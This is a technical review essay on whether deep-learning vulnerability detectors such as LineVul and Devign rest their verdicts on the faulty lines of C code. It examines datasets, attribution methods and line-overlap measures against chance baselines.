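# Whether vulnerability classifiers with high benchmark scores base their verdicts on the faulty code

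## What a vulnerability classifier is scored on, and how one asks which code it used

A software vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit to harm a program's users or the system it runs on. In C and C++, many vulnerabilities are memory errors, such as writing past the end of an array, freeing the same block twice, or following a pointer that holds no valid address. Programmers have long searched for such defects with static analysers, tools that examine code without running it. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained neural networks to find them. These *code classifiers* take a piece of source code, usually one function, and output a label, or *verdict*, such as "vulnerable" or "safe".

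In *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023) report that the state of the art is an F1 score of 91 out of 100 on code from real projects. A score that high means the verdicts mostly match the labels, but it doesn't show which part of each function produced the verdict. A classifier can be right for reasons unrelated to the bug.

### One function in, one label out

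In *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) define the task as binary classification, in which a model labels the raw source of a single function 1 if it is vulnerable and 0 if it is not. The output cannot include a line number.

Many of the classifiers are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A tokeniser cuts the source text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of longer names, and the network turns each token into a vector. In pre-training, the network is trained to fill in hidden tokens in a large amount of code. Researchers then fine-tune it for vulnerability detection by replacing the layer that predicts hidden tokens with one that outputs a label, and training the whole network further on a smaller set of labelled functions.

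CodeBERT, a common baseline, was pre-trained on code paired with natural-language text. LineVul starts from CodeBERT and adds a ranking of the lines in a flagged function. CodeT5 has a second half that can generate text, and its pre-training gives special treatment to the names of variables and functions. These models are small. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists CodeBERT at 125 million parameters and its version of CodeT5 at 60 million. Graph networks such as Devign instead turn the function into a graph whose edges follow its syntax, control flow and data flow. They update each node from its neighbours several times, then pool the nodes into one verdict.

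### What the scores count

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 functions, 60 are vulnerable. A classifier flags 80 functions, 48 of which are vulnerable. *Precision* is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, 48 out of 80, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of vulnerable functions that the classifier flags, 48 out of 60, or 80%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 69%.

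Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 95.6% in this example, but a program that answered "safe" every time would get 94%. Ding and colleagues reject accuracy for this reason. They also object to F1 because it combines missed bugs and false alarms into one score, although nearly all code in practice is safe and false alarms are what wears developers out.

F1 also depends on the share of vulnerable functions in the test set. In the Linux kernel part of the Devign data, about 68% of the functions are labeled vulnerable, so a classifier that always answered "vulnerable" would get an F1 of about 81%. On the same part, Zhou and colleagues report an F1 of 85% for their own model and 80% for one of the networks they compare it with.

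None of these scores depends on where the bug is. Each function is counted in one of four groups, according to whether it is vulnerable and whether the classifier flagged it, and the scores are ratios of those counts. The faulty line may not even reach the classifier, because CodeBERT-style models commonly read at most 512 tokens and drop the rest. In *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) had to truncate 426 of the vulnerable functions in their test set, about two in five. If the bug is in the part that was cut, flagging the function still earns full credit.

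### Three models that all get it right

Steenhoek and colleagues illustrate the problem with a few lines of C, shown here as a complete function with the faulty access turned into a write:

```c
1  void f(void) {
2    char buf[10];
3    printf("%d\n", sizeof(buf));
4    buf[11] = 0; }
```

The array has ten slots, numbered 0 to 9, so line 4 writes outside it. Line 3 prints the size of the array and is harmless.

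Model A has learned that `printf` tends to appear in vulnerable functions, and flags this one because of line 3. Model B reacts to the buffer operations, an allocation followed by an access. Model C follows the path through the function, tracks the buffer's size and checks every index against it. All three answer "vulnerable" and earn one true positive, so no score computed on this function can distinguish them.

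Changing the index from 11 to 9 would make the function safe. C would then classify it as safe, but A and B would still flag it. Removing the `printf` instead would leave the overflow in place, but A would classify the function as safe. Whether these errors lower A's benchmark score depends on how often such cases appear in the test set. If `printf` consistently occurs with the vulnerable label in both the training and test functions, A will score well.

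Model A relies on a *shortcut*, a feature that goes with the label in a dataset but does not cause the vulnerability. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) list code length, variable names and certain programming constructs as possible shortcuts. They point out that a network that uses them is still doing what it was trained to do, which is to separate two classes of examples. The C function `memcpy`, which copies data, may be an example. In the vulnerable half of the Devign data, Pintore and colleagues found `memcpy` 766 times, but found `strcpy`, another copying function, in only 36 functions. They suspect that a classifier trained on this data learns to treat `memcpy` as a sign of danger. However, their counts cover only vulnerable functions, and `memcpy` would be a shortcut only if it were also rarer in the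 safe ones.

Model B is harder to judge. It reacts to *potentially vulnerable statements* (PVSs), which are statements of a kind that can cause a vulnerability, such as a buffer access or a call to `free`, whether or not they cause one here. These statements are part of the bug, so B differs from Model A, but B could still use the number of them as a shortcut. In the Big-Vul dataset, Steenhoek and colleagues count 146 PVSs in the average vulnerable function and 50 in the average safe one, presumably in part because the vulnerable functions are longer. Counting PVSs would therefore help a classifier on Big-Vul, but not on the D2A dataset, where both averages are 111.

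### The datasets

Most labels for real code come from commits (recorded changes to a project's code) that fix a known vulnerability. Researchers label the earlier version of each changed function vulnerable, and the repaired version and the untouched functions safe. This method takes little effort and scales to large datasets, but a commit that repairs one function often changes others too, for instance to pass on a new error code, and the earlier versions of those functions are also labelled vulnerable. Ding and colleagues had three people read 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each of several datasets and judge whether each function really contained a vulnerability.

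Some datasets also have *reference lines*, which are lines marked as faulty, usually because the fix changed or removed them. How reliable these marks are is a separate question.

**Big-Vul**, described in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020), pairs code changes with entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It covers 3,754 vulnerabilities from 348 GitHub projects. The paper on a later dataset, *MegaVul* (2024), lists incomplete and wrongly merged functions among Big-Vul's defects, and Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of its vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training examples.

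**Devign**, which shares its name with the graph network, draws on four C projects: the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg. Four security researchers spent 600 hours sorting the commits by hand. But they judged whole commits, and every function in an accepted commit received that commit's label, which helps explain why the labels are no better than Big-Vul's.

To build **D2A**, Zheng, Pujar and colleagues (2021) ran the static analyser Infer on code before and after thousands of likely bug fixes. They labelled a warning a real bug if it disappeared with the fix, and a false alarm if no fix ever removed it. Each example includes the bug's location and the steps leading to it, as reported by Infer.

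Ding and colleagues built **PrimeVul** to fix these problems. They merged Big-Vul with three similar collections, removed duplicates, and kept a function as vulnerable only if it was the only function its commit changed or if the vulnerability's official description pointed to it. The test functions are newer than the training functions. PrimeVul also includes 5,480 pairs of a vulnerable function and its *fixed twin*, the patched version, which shares at least 80% of its text. Classifiers score far lower on PrimeVul than on Big-Vul. *Learning to Focus* (2025) uses the lines that each fixing commit changed as its reference lines.

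Two further datasets consist of artificial code. The National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software developed **Juliet** and first released it in 2010, according to *Juliet 1.3 Changes From 1.2*, a note from the US standards institute NIST. The current C and C++ version has 64,099 test cases, according to NIST's *Juliet C/C++ 1.3 with extra support*. Juliet was built to test static analysers, and its answers are visible in the code, so a classifier that reads names and comments could use those instead of the fault itself. Zhou and colleagues note that the words "good" and "bad" appear in the code, and a comment in one file of *juliet test suite c 1 3*, a copy of the suite on the sharing site Hugging Face, explains that the "BadSource" uses a small buffer.

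**s-bAbI**, from *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (Sestili, Snavely and VanHoudnos, 2018), generates short C programs. Each program is a single `main` function with loops, conditions and writes to arrays, and the generator labels every line. It labels each write as safe or unsafe and marks whether one has to follow the control flow to tell.

The table gives the sizes of Big-Vul, Devign and D2A as Steenhoek and colleagues used them, the sizes of the artificial sets from Suneja and colleagues, and the full size of PrimeVul. The label accuracy for D2A comes from a review of 57 examples by Zheng and colleagues. The other label accuracies come from Ding and colleagues, who took the Big-Vul figure from earlier work.

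| Dataset | Functions | Labelled vulnerable | Label accuracy | Reference lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 188,636 | 5.8% | 25% | yes, from the fix |
| Devign | 27,318 | 45.6% | 24% | no |
| D2A | 5,239 | 53.4% | 53% | yes, from Infer |
| PrimeVul | 235,768 | 3.0% | 86–92% | only by going back to the fix |
| Juliet | about 118,000 | about 35% | set by design | yes |
| s-bAbI | about 475,000 | about 50% | set by design | yes |

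In the two best-known datasets of real code, three out of four "vulnerable" labels are wrong. A classifier that reproduces these labels very accurately can hardly have learned to recognize vulnerabilities alone.

### Scoring the tokens

To find out which code a verdict rests on, researchers compute an *attribution score* for each token, a number representing how much the token contributed to the verdict. In the example function, the scores should ideally be high on line 3 for Model A and on lines 2 and 4 for Models B and C. Even a perfect attribution method would reveal Model A's reliance on line 3 but could not distinguish Model B from Model C.

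The cheapest scores come from inside the transformer. In each layer the network multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for each token. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, one attention head computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad H = AV$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The softmax turns each row of $A$ into positive numbers that add up to 1. The entry $A_{ij}$ is an *attention weight*, the share that token $j$'s value takes in the new representation of token $i$. If the row for `buf` on line 4 has 0.6 in the column for `10`, then 60% of the weight in that head's output for `buf` falls on the value vector of `10`.

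Pintore and colleagues score each token by adding up the attention it receives from all the others, over all heads of a layer. Adding up the attention it gives would not distinguish between tokens, because each row of attention weights sums to 1. CodeBERT has twelve layers of twelve heads each, so the method requires choosing a layer. LineVul uses the first, and Pintore and colleagues try both the first and the last. Attention weights describe how a layer mixes tokens, and the formula for the score does not include the verdict.

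Gradient methods start from the verdict, taken as the network's score $F(x)$ for "vulnerable" on input $x$. *Gradient saliency* is the size of the derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the score would change if token $i$'s vector changed slightly. *Input times gradient* multiplies that derivative by the input value. Since a token's vector has many coordinates, the software calculates a value for each coordinate and combines them into one score per token.

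Both methods can miss an input that matters, because they only test small changes around the actual input. Suppose the score rises with an input up to 1 and then stays flat, $F(x)=\min(x,1)$, and the input is 2. The slope at 2 is zero, so both methods give zero, although without the input the score would be 0 and not 1. *Integrated gradients* avoid this by adding up the slopes along the way from a neutral baseline $x'$, for instance a row of padding tokens, to the real input:

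$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with the baseline at 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the score. In general, the integrated gradients of all inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a weighted sum of the gradients at a number of points on the path. The user chooses the baseline, and this choice can change the result.

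*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts from the output score and works back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed into it according to fixed rules. Pintore and colleagues use AttnLRP, a version with rules for attention layers. DeepLift also works backwards, but it propagates differences from a baseline.

*SHAP*, which is based on game theory, measures how much the score changes when a token is added, averaged over all the orders in which the tokens could be added. Suppose the score is 0.1 with neither of two tokens present, 0.5 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second, and 0.9 with both. The first token adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so it gets 0.5. By the same calculation, the second gets 0.3. With hundreds of tokens, there are far too many orders to try, so the software has to estimate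 the average.

Steenhoek and colleagues use saliency, input times gradient, DeepLift and SHAP, because different methods can give different explanations of the same verdict. An explanation's *faithfulness* is the extent to which it reflects what the model used, and researchers disagree about how faithful each method is.

### From tokens to lines

Attribution scores are given to tokens, but the reference marks whole lines, so Pintore and colleagues sum the scores of all tokens in a line and then rescale the sums to between 0 and 1. To show the effect on the earlier function, we can split it at every word, number and punctuation mark and give each token an invented score. Each gets a background score of 0.02, except `10`, which gets 0.10, and `11`, which gets 0.15. These scores describe a classifier much like B or C.

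| Line | Code | Tokens | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `void f(void) {` | 6 | 0.12 | 0.020 |
| 2 | `char buf[10];` | 6 | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| 3 | `printf("%d\n", sizeof(buf));` | 15 | 0.30 | 0.020 |
| 4 | `buf[11] = 0; }` | 8 | 0.29 | 0.036 |

The harmless `printf` line ranks first because it has fifteen tokens, whose background scores add up to slightly more than the total for line 4, which contains the highest-scoring token in the function. Anyone looking only at the top-ranked line would take this classifier for Model A.

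Gradient-based scores complicate the sum further because they can be negative, when a token counts toward "safe", so a line with strong scores in both directions can total near zero. Pintore and colleagues repeated their measurements with absolute values and got nearly the same results, so this seems to matter little on their data. Steenhoek and colleagues do not compute line scores. They average the scores of the fragments that make up each name or symbol, so that a long name does not score higher just because of its length. Averaging over a whole line would rank line 4 first here, but it has the opposite weakness of favoring short lines. A single stray high score can put a line that holds only a closing brace above every other line in the function.

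## Researchers reading the highlighted code by hand

Once every line has a score, researchers can colour the code by score. Someone who knows the bug then reads the function and judges whether the highest-scoring parts are related to the bug. Researchers have done this since at least 2019, and most came to doubt the classifier.

### Semicolons, brackets and equality signs

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019), Warnecke, Arp and colleagues rebuilt VulDeePecker, an early detector based on a recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time. VulDeePecker classifies short slices of code instead of whole functions. It replaces numbers, strings and the programmer's own names with placeholders such as `INT0` and `VAR0`, then cuts every slice to 50 tokens. The rebuilt version reached an F1 of about 82% on a dataset of 39,757 slices.

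They applied six attribution methods and read the results as a security analyst would. One slice contains a buffer overflow, and these are the lines that matter:

```cpp
data = new wchar_t[50];
wchar_t source[100];
memmove(data, source, 100*sizeof(wchar_t));
```

The last line copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. The network received this instead:

```
INT0 ] ;
wchar_t VAR0 [ INT0 ] ;
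memmove ( VAR0 , VAR1 , INT0 * sizeof ( wchar_t ) ) ;
```

The cut removed most of the first line, and both sizes became `INT0`. A safe version with two buffers of 100 would have produced exactly the same tokens, so a correct verdict on this slice can't have come from comparing the two sizes. Warnecke and colleagues warn that an analyst who sees `INT0` highlighted will take it for a buffer size, although the network had no access to the numbers.

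The researchers also noticed high scores on many semicolons, brackets and equality signs, and took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network had learned peculiarities of its training data. That is plausible, but they don't report how many slices they read or how often punctuation scored high. They also observed that neighbouring tokens mostly had the same colour, so a semicolon may have scored high because of the function call next to it.

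For a detector of malicious PDF files in the same paper, the researchers also counted how often JavaScript occurs in each class. It appears in 88% of the malicious documents and about 6% of the harmless ones, which explains why the number of JavaScript elements dominated the highlights. A similar count of punctuation in vulnerable and safe slices would have made the case against VulDeePecker much stronger.

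### Two printed functions

*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) examined four detectors. Three of them, including VulDeePecker, read code as a sequence of tokens. To measure the importance of each token, the researchers used LEMNA, a method that randomly alters the input many times and fits simple formulas to the resulting verdicts. The fourth detector, Devign, is a graph network, which LEMNA can't handle, so they measured importance by each node's activation (the size of its internal values). The paper prints one function for each kind of model. It mentions similar behaviour in the other token-based detectors but gives no number.

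In the function for the token-based models, the faulty lines are three calls to `sprintf`, which writes text into a buffer without checking its size. The network flagged the function, but the highest scores went to the parameter list and a `switch` statement above the calls. Chakraborty and colleagues judged these lines unrelated to the bug.

Devign flagged the other function, which comes from FFmpeg, but the token-based models missed it. The lines most important to Devign's verdict did not include the faulty line either, but each shared a variable with it. The researchers took this as evidence that the graph network follows the flow of data.

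However, the parameter list in the `sprintf` function declares `buf`, the buffer that all three calls write into. If sharing a variable with the faulty line makes a line related to the bug, the parameter list is related too. The contrast between the two kinds of model therefore comes partly from judging their highlights by different standards and from using different attribution methods. The better-looking highlights did not go with better detection either. After retraining on code from Chromium and Debian, Devign had an F1 of about 30%, and so did SySeVR, one of the token-based detectors.

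The paper has better evidence elsewhere for its broader claim that these detectors learned quirks of their datasets. More than two thirds of the samples in some of the original datasets were duplicates after preprocessing, and F1 fell by about 73% on average when the researchers tested the existing detectors on real projects without retraining them.

### How far an example can carry

A single function can show that a classifier can give weight to something irrelevant, provided the attribution method is right about that function. If the highest-ranked line is a comment, for example, it can't be defended as relevant on the grounds that it shares variables with the faulty code. But a few chosen functions don't show how often this happens.

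Suppose a classifier correctly flags 937 vulnerable functions and relies on the faulty lines in 95% of them. It relies on something else in the other 47 or so. A paper has room to show only two or three functions, so a critic could choose ones with absurd highlights, and an admirer ones with sensible highlights from the other 890, all of them real.

Drawing the functions at random solves this, but a small sample still gives an imprecise estimate. If a reader draws 20 functions at random and finds 5 whose top-ranked line is irrelevant, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 49%. Finding none in 20 would still be compatible with a rate of up to 14%.

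Reassuring highlights deserve the same suspicion, since high scores on an allocation and an access fit Model B as well as Model C.

People may also overlook signs of a shortcut. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, compared three kinds of explanation for image classifiers on two datasets. The explanations often contained substantial information about a network's reliance on irrelevant features, but in a form people often could not perceive. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with code, where a reader has to judge hundreds of coloured tokens.

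Sotgiu, Pintor and Biggio (2022), in *Explainability-based Debugging of Machine Learning for Vulnerability Discovery*, also object to examining examples one by one, because this reveals a problem only locally. They propose a systematic method that uses the output of attribution techniques to find faults in a model's design and training. They apply it to CodeBERT on the Devign dataset and conclude that spurious correlations consistently steer the model's decisions despite its impressive performance. All three later worked with Giorgio Piras on a score for the overlap between highlighted and faulty lines.

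### The ten highest-scoring lines

Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, combined manual reading of the highlighted code with counts. To explain the models' predictions, they used the LIT toolkit to score tokens for five transformers and GNNExplainer to score graph edges for two graph networks. They then added up the token scores in each line and kept the ten highest-scoring lines of every test function.

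When the researchers trained nine models three times each on the Devign data, all nine gave the same stable verdict on only 7% of the test functions. The models' highlighted lines overlapped more, with a mean of about 4.6 shared lines out of ten across all 21 pairs. LineVul and the graph network ReGVD shared the most, with an average of 6.88, and Devign and the transformer PLBART shared the fewest, with 3.38.

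Steenhoek and colleagues don't report how much overlap to expect by chance, so an overlap of 4.6 lines is weak evidence that the models learned the same features. Two random choices of ten lines from a 20-line function would share five on average, and in a function of ten lines or fewer they would share every line.

The researchers sampled correct detections, false alarms and missed vulnerabilities to read, but did not state how many. They noticed that the models commonly highlighted loops, conditions, function signatures, memory operations and lines that print error messages. They then checked most of these impressions by counting keywords in the top ten lines and in the functions as a whole.

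| Keyword | Per 100 lines of the function | Per 100 highlighted lines, lowest to highest model | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| `error` | 1.0 | 2.3–3.5 | 2.79 |
| `print` | 1.0 | 1.2–2.7 | 1.78 |
| `alloc` | 1.0 | 1.1–2.2 | 1.52 |
| `for` | 2.6 | 2.0–6.9 | 1.47 |
| `memset` | 0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 1.39 |
| `memcpy` | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 | 1.21 |
| `while` | 0.4 | 0.4–0.7 | 1.12 |
| `if` | 10.8 | 9.5–14.7 | 1.10 |

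The count confirms only some of their impressions. Lines with `error` are almost three times as common among the highlighted lines as in the functions overall. Conditions are barely overrepresented, and `if` appears often in the highlights because it is common in C functions. Devign accounts for much of the figure for `for`, and one of the seven models highlighted `for` less often than its share of the code would suggest.

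Even the result for `error` may partly reflect line length. Lines that print error messages tend to be long, and summed scores favour long lines, as with the harmless `printf` line in the earlier example. Function signatures, which the researchers did not count, are often long too.

One of their printed examples is a function from FFmpeg that allocates memory for a variable called `name` and never frees it. LineVul flagged the function correctly. Its ten highest-scoring lines include the signature, two lines that return error codes and several that use the length of the name, but not the allocation. In other functions, the highlighted control structures and memory calls did belong to the code that leads to the bug. The researchers also found correct verdicts on functions whose faulty code lay beyond the transformer's input limit. These verdicts are stronger evidence than any highlighting,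 because the transformer cannot have based them on code it never received.

Ni, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection*, did most of the reading with a parser. They trained five detectors on the MegaVul dataset and took the ten highest-scoring lines of every vulnerable function that a detector flagged correctly. The scores came from attention for LineVul and SVulD, GNNExplainer for Devign and IVDetect, and DeepLift for ReVeal. The parser then counted statements of 15 types in those lines.

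More than half of the total were function calls or field expressions, which access a member of a data structure. Loops, jumps and `switch` statements were rare. Ni and colleagues read some of these functions by hand and suggest that loops and jumps are usually simple and less likely to contain vulnerabilities, whereas calls and field accesses are risky operations.

The numbers do not support that reading, because they are not compared with the rest of the code. Ten lines picked at random from a C function would also contain many calls and few loops. The missing comparison probably explains why the numbers seem to conflict with the 2022 study, in which loops were among the common highlights. A `for` loop can be overrepresented in the top ten lines and still be rare there, because it occurs in fewer than 3 of every 100 lines.

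The count also leaves out false alarms. On MegaVul, LineVul had the best precision of the five detectors, 11.7%, so nearly nine out of ten functions it flagged were labelled safe. If calls and field accesses rank just as high in those functions, they don't distinguish vulnerable code from safe code.

### Comments, and code beyond the cut

Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski (2025) give the most detailed reading of one classifier's errors, in *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction*. They retrained LineVul on Big-Vul and got an F1 of 92%. LineVul flagged 937 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions in the test set and missed the other 118. They scored the tokens with layered integrated gradients, summed the scores in each line, and counted every line with a positive total as contributing to the verdict.

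In the 937 detected functions, 62% of the reference lines had a positive total. Al Debeyan and colleagues infer that in the other 38% of cases the verdict did not rest on the vulnerable lines. But they treat a share of lines as a share of verdicts. If a function has three faulty lines and two of them contribute, the verdict may well rest on the bug. Their figures are also inconsistent, since the abstract puts the share of verdicts that did not rest on the vulnerable lines at 43%, and the conclusion implies the same.

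Reading the highlights by hand revealed two patterns. LineVul gave weight to statements that manage memory or validate input but were not faulty, much as Model B would. In 39% of the detected functions, at least one comment line also had a positive total. A comment cannot cause a vulnerability, so this is good evidence that LineVul uses irrelevant text. But a slightly positive total on a single comment was enough for a function to count, so the figure does not show that 39% of the verdicts depended on comments.

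They then cleaned the dataset by adding the patched versions of the vulnerable functions as safe examples, deleting all comments, and dropping every vulnerable function that no longer differed from its patched version. The last step cut the number of vulnerable functions from 10,900 to 7,716. F1 rose to 96%, and the share of reference lines with a positive total rose to 68%.

The paper presents the gain as the benefit of removing bias, but if LineVul had owed its high score to using comments as a shortcut, deleting them should have lowered that score. A more likely cause is the removal of functions whose fixes had changed only comments. Many of these functions were probably mislabelled, and the two scores come from different versions of the dataset. Since all three changes were made together, there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

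The researchers also examined all 118 missed functions by hand. In these functions, a positive score marks a line that counted toward "safe". The researchers concluded that CodeBERT's limit of 512 tokens was the main cause of the misses, and found that 69% of the vulnerable lines in Big-Vul lie beyond it (68% elsewhere in the paper). This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that LineVul gave positive totals to 62% of the faulty lines, because the network never receives lines beyond the limit and so cannot score them. Perhaps the 62% covers only lines within the limit, or the missed functions contain a very large share of the faulty lines.

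To test their explanation, they replaced CodeBERT with LongCoder, a model for longer inputs, and raised the input limit to 1,024 tokens. Recall on the original data rose from 88% to 93%, and F1 from 92% to 94%. These gains support the explanation, although LongCoder differs from CodeBERT in more than input length. On the cleaned data, F1 was 96% with either model, and recall was a point lower with LongCoder. The cleaning may have removed many of the functions that the longer input had helped to catch.

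## Measuring the overlap between highlighted lines and faulty lines

If a dataset marks the faulty lines, a program can compare them with the highest-scoring lines in every function and report one number for the whole test set. Nobody has to choose examples or judge whether a highlighted line is "related" to the bug. The best-known result comes from LineVul and favours the classifier, but later studies with stricter measures mostly concluded the opposite. Few of the later studies calculated what random highlighting would have scored, and without that baseline it is hard to interpret the overlap, whether high or low.

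### LineVul's ranked list

Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022) designed their classifier, *LineVul*, to flag suspicious lines as well as suspicious functions. After LineVul flags a function, a program adds up each token's attention scores over the twelve layers, adds up the token totals in each line, and sorts the lines from highest total to lowest. (Pintore and colleagues describe the ranking as using only the first layer.) The researchers then calculate the *top-10 accuracy*, the share of correctly flagged vulnerable functions with at least one faulty line among the first ten. For Big-Vul it was 65%.

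This looks like good evidence that LineVul attends to the bug. It was trained only on labels for whole functions, which don't show which lines are faulty. Five other attribution methods applied to the same classifier, including saliency, DeepLift and integrated gradients, scored between 52% and 58%. CppCheck, a static analyser, scored 15%. In the median function, LineVul's list puts only one harmless line ahead of the first faulty one, compared with three or four for the other attribution methods.

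CppCheck is a weak baseline here because it reports a line only when one of its patterns matches, and may report none, while attention always fills all ten places. In a function with fewer than ten lines, the top ten is the whole function, so any order gets full credit. Fu and Tantithamthavorn acknowledge that this applies to 1,840 of the 10,900 vulnerable functions in Big-Vul, but report that attention also came out ahead when they counted only the first three or five lines. This shows which attribution method ranks best, but not whether any of them beats a random order.

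### What a random order would score

For a function with $n$ lines, of which $m$ are faulty, a random order puts at least one faulty line in the first ten with probability

$$P = 1 - \binom{n-m}{10}\Big/\binom{n}{10}$$

Fu and Tantithamthavorn report that 7% of the lines in the median vulnerable function are faulty, with quartiles at 2.5% and 20%. The table gives the probability for some functions with about those shares of faulty lines.

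| Lines | Faulty lines | Share faulty | Random top-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 100 | 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 57 | 4 | 7% | 55% |
| 28 | 2 | 7% | 60% |
| 14 | 1 | 7% | 71% |
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 96% |

A random order therefore scores between 53% and 71% on functions with the median share of faulty lines, and LineVul's 65% is near the middle of that range. We can also use the quartiles to bound a random order's score on the whole dataset. It would succeed at most 25% of the time in the quarter of functions with the smallest share of faulty lines, and at least 89% of the time in the quarter with the largest. Applying the same calculation to the two middle quarters gives an average between 41% and 74%. LineVul may be well above chance or slightly below it, and the paper doesn't include a random baseline to show which.

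The number of harmless lines ranked above the first faulty line is better evidence. A median of one means that at least half of the functions had a faulty line in first or second place. Given the same quartiles, a random order could do this in at most 40% of functions. The other attribution methods had medians of three and four, which chance could explain.

But the two LineVul results are hard to reconcile. If at least half of the functions have a faulty line in the first two places, it is surprising that only 65% have one in the first ten. One possible reason is the 512-token limit. Functions whose faulty lines all lie beyond it may count as failures in the top-10 accuracy but be left out of the count of harmless lines. The median would then come from an easier set of functions, and the comparison with chance would no longer hold.

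A ranking may beat chance simply because it favours long lines. Summed scores do favour them, as in the earlier `printf` example, and the lines that fixes change may be longer than average because they often contain calls with several arguments. Sorting the lines by their number of tokens would therefore be a fairer baseline than a random order, but Fu and Tantithamthavorn don't report that comparison either.

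They also measured how much code a reader would have to inspect across the whole test set. Using LineVul's ranking, a reader would find 20% of the faulty lines by inspecting 0.75% of the code, or 3,786 of 504,886 lines. Much of this efficiency comes from LineVul's verdicts on whole functions. Faulty lines make up 0.88% of all the code but 7% of the median vulnerable function, so skipping the functions LineVul calls safe already makes a randomly chosen line several times more likely to be faulty.

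### The same ranking on other data

*Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* (2024) reports top-10 accuracies for LineVul of 80% to 87%, averaged over repeated runs. The rise from 65% could come from better attention, but shorter functions or more faulty lines per function would also raise the accuracy.

*ANVIL* (2024), a paper on a rival tool, reports a harder test of LineVul. It ran LineVul, trained on Big-Vul, on 273 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul projects that occur in neither Big-Vul nor Devign. LineVul ranked a faulty line first in 4% of the functions, in the top three in 17%, and in the top five in 30%.

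LineVul's results are about what chance would give. The 512-token limit left it with about 25 lines per function, of which an average of 1.7 were faulty (455 in total). In a 25-line function with one faulty line, ranking the lines at random would score 4%, 12% and 20% on the same three measures. With two faulty lines, it would score 8%, 23% and 37%.

The paper also reports a *ROC-AUC* of 49.6% for LineVul. This is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty line scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would give 50%. However, the harmless lines include those of 9,273 safe functions, and attention totals from different functions may not be comparable. The rankings within functions are better evidence. They apparently cover all 273 functions, whether or not LineVul flagged them, and there is little reason to expect attention to concentrate on the bug in a function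 that LineVul classifies as safe. The result therefore shows that the ranking fails on unfamiliar projects, but not which lines LineVul attends to when its verdict is right.

ANVIL has a language model reconstruct each line from the surrounding code and gives high scores to lines that differ from the reconstruction. It ranked a faulty line in the top five in 41% of the functions. The gap between this and LineVul's 30% may understate ANVIL's advantage, because ANVIL had to rank about 141 lines per function, with three or four of them faulty, and a random order would succeed on those functions only 10% to 14% of the time.

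### Hand-labelled lines in Juliet+

The lines changed by a fix are only a stand-in for the faulty code. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Can Deep Learning Models Learn the Vulnerable Patterns for Vulnerability Detection?* by labelling lines by hand in the Java version of the Juliet suite. They call the labelled version Juliet+.

One of their examples is an integer overflow. The *source* line sets a variable of type `byte` to its largest possible value, and the *sink* line adds 1 to it. A safe version either sets the variable to 2 or checks the value before adding. The researchers marked the source and sink lines in vulnerable samples, and the line that makes the code safe in safe samples.

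They turned each sample into a data dependency graph whose nodes are statements, and replaced the variable names with placeholders. Removing duplicates left 29,990 samples, just over half of them vulnerable. They then trained four networks, each with an attention layer that gives every statement a score. HAN, SAN and BLSTM-att read the statements in sequence, and R-GCN-att is a graph network. All four got an F1 above 95%.

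The researchers then checked how high the marked statements ranked by attention, averaging over ten training runs. They report that about one statement in eight is marked in vulnerable samples and one in sixteen in safe ones. Since nearly every vulnerable sample has two marked statements and nearly every safe one has one, samples of both kinds should average about 16 statements. The chance column below is calculated for that length. All figures are percentages.

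| Marked statement | Where it ranks | Chance | HAN | SAN | BLSTM-att | R-GCN-att |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix, in safe samples | first | 6 | 18 | 20 | 9 | 57 |
| | first three | 19 | 52 | 48 | 27 | 77 |
| | top half | 50 | 73 | 62 | 41 | 86 |
| Source or sink | first | 13 | 24 | 28 | 18 | 29 |
| | first three | 35 | 52 | 52 | 46 | 58 |
| | top half | 77 | 87 | 81 | 80 | 83 |
| Source and sink, average rank | top 30% | 13–18 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 18 |
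| | top half | 47–50 | 46 | 40 | 38 | 54 |

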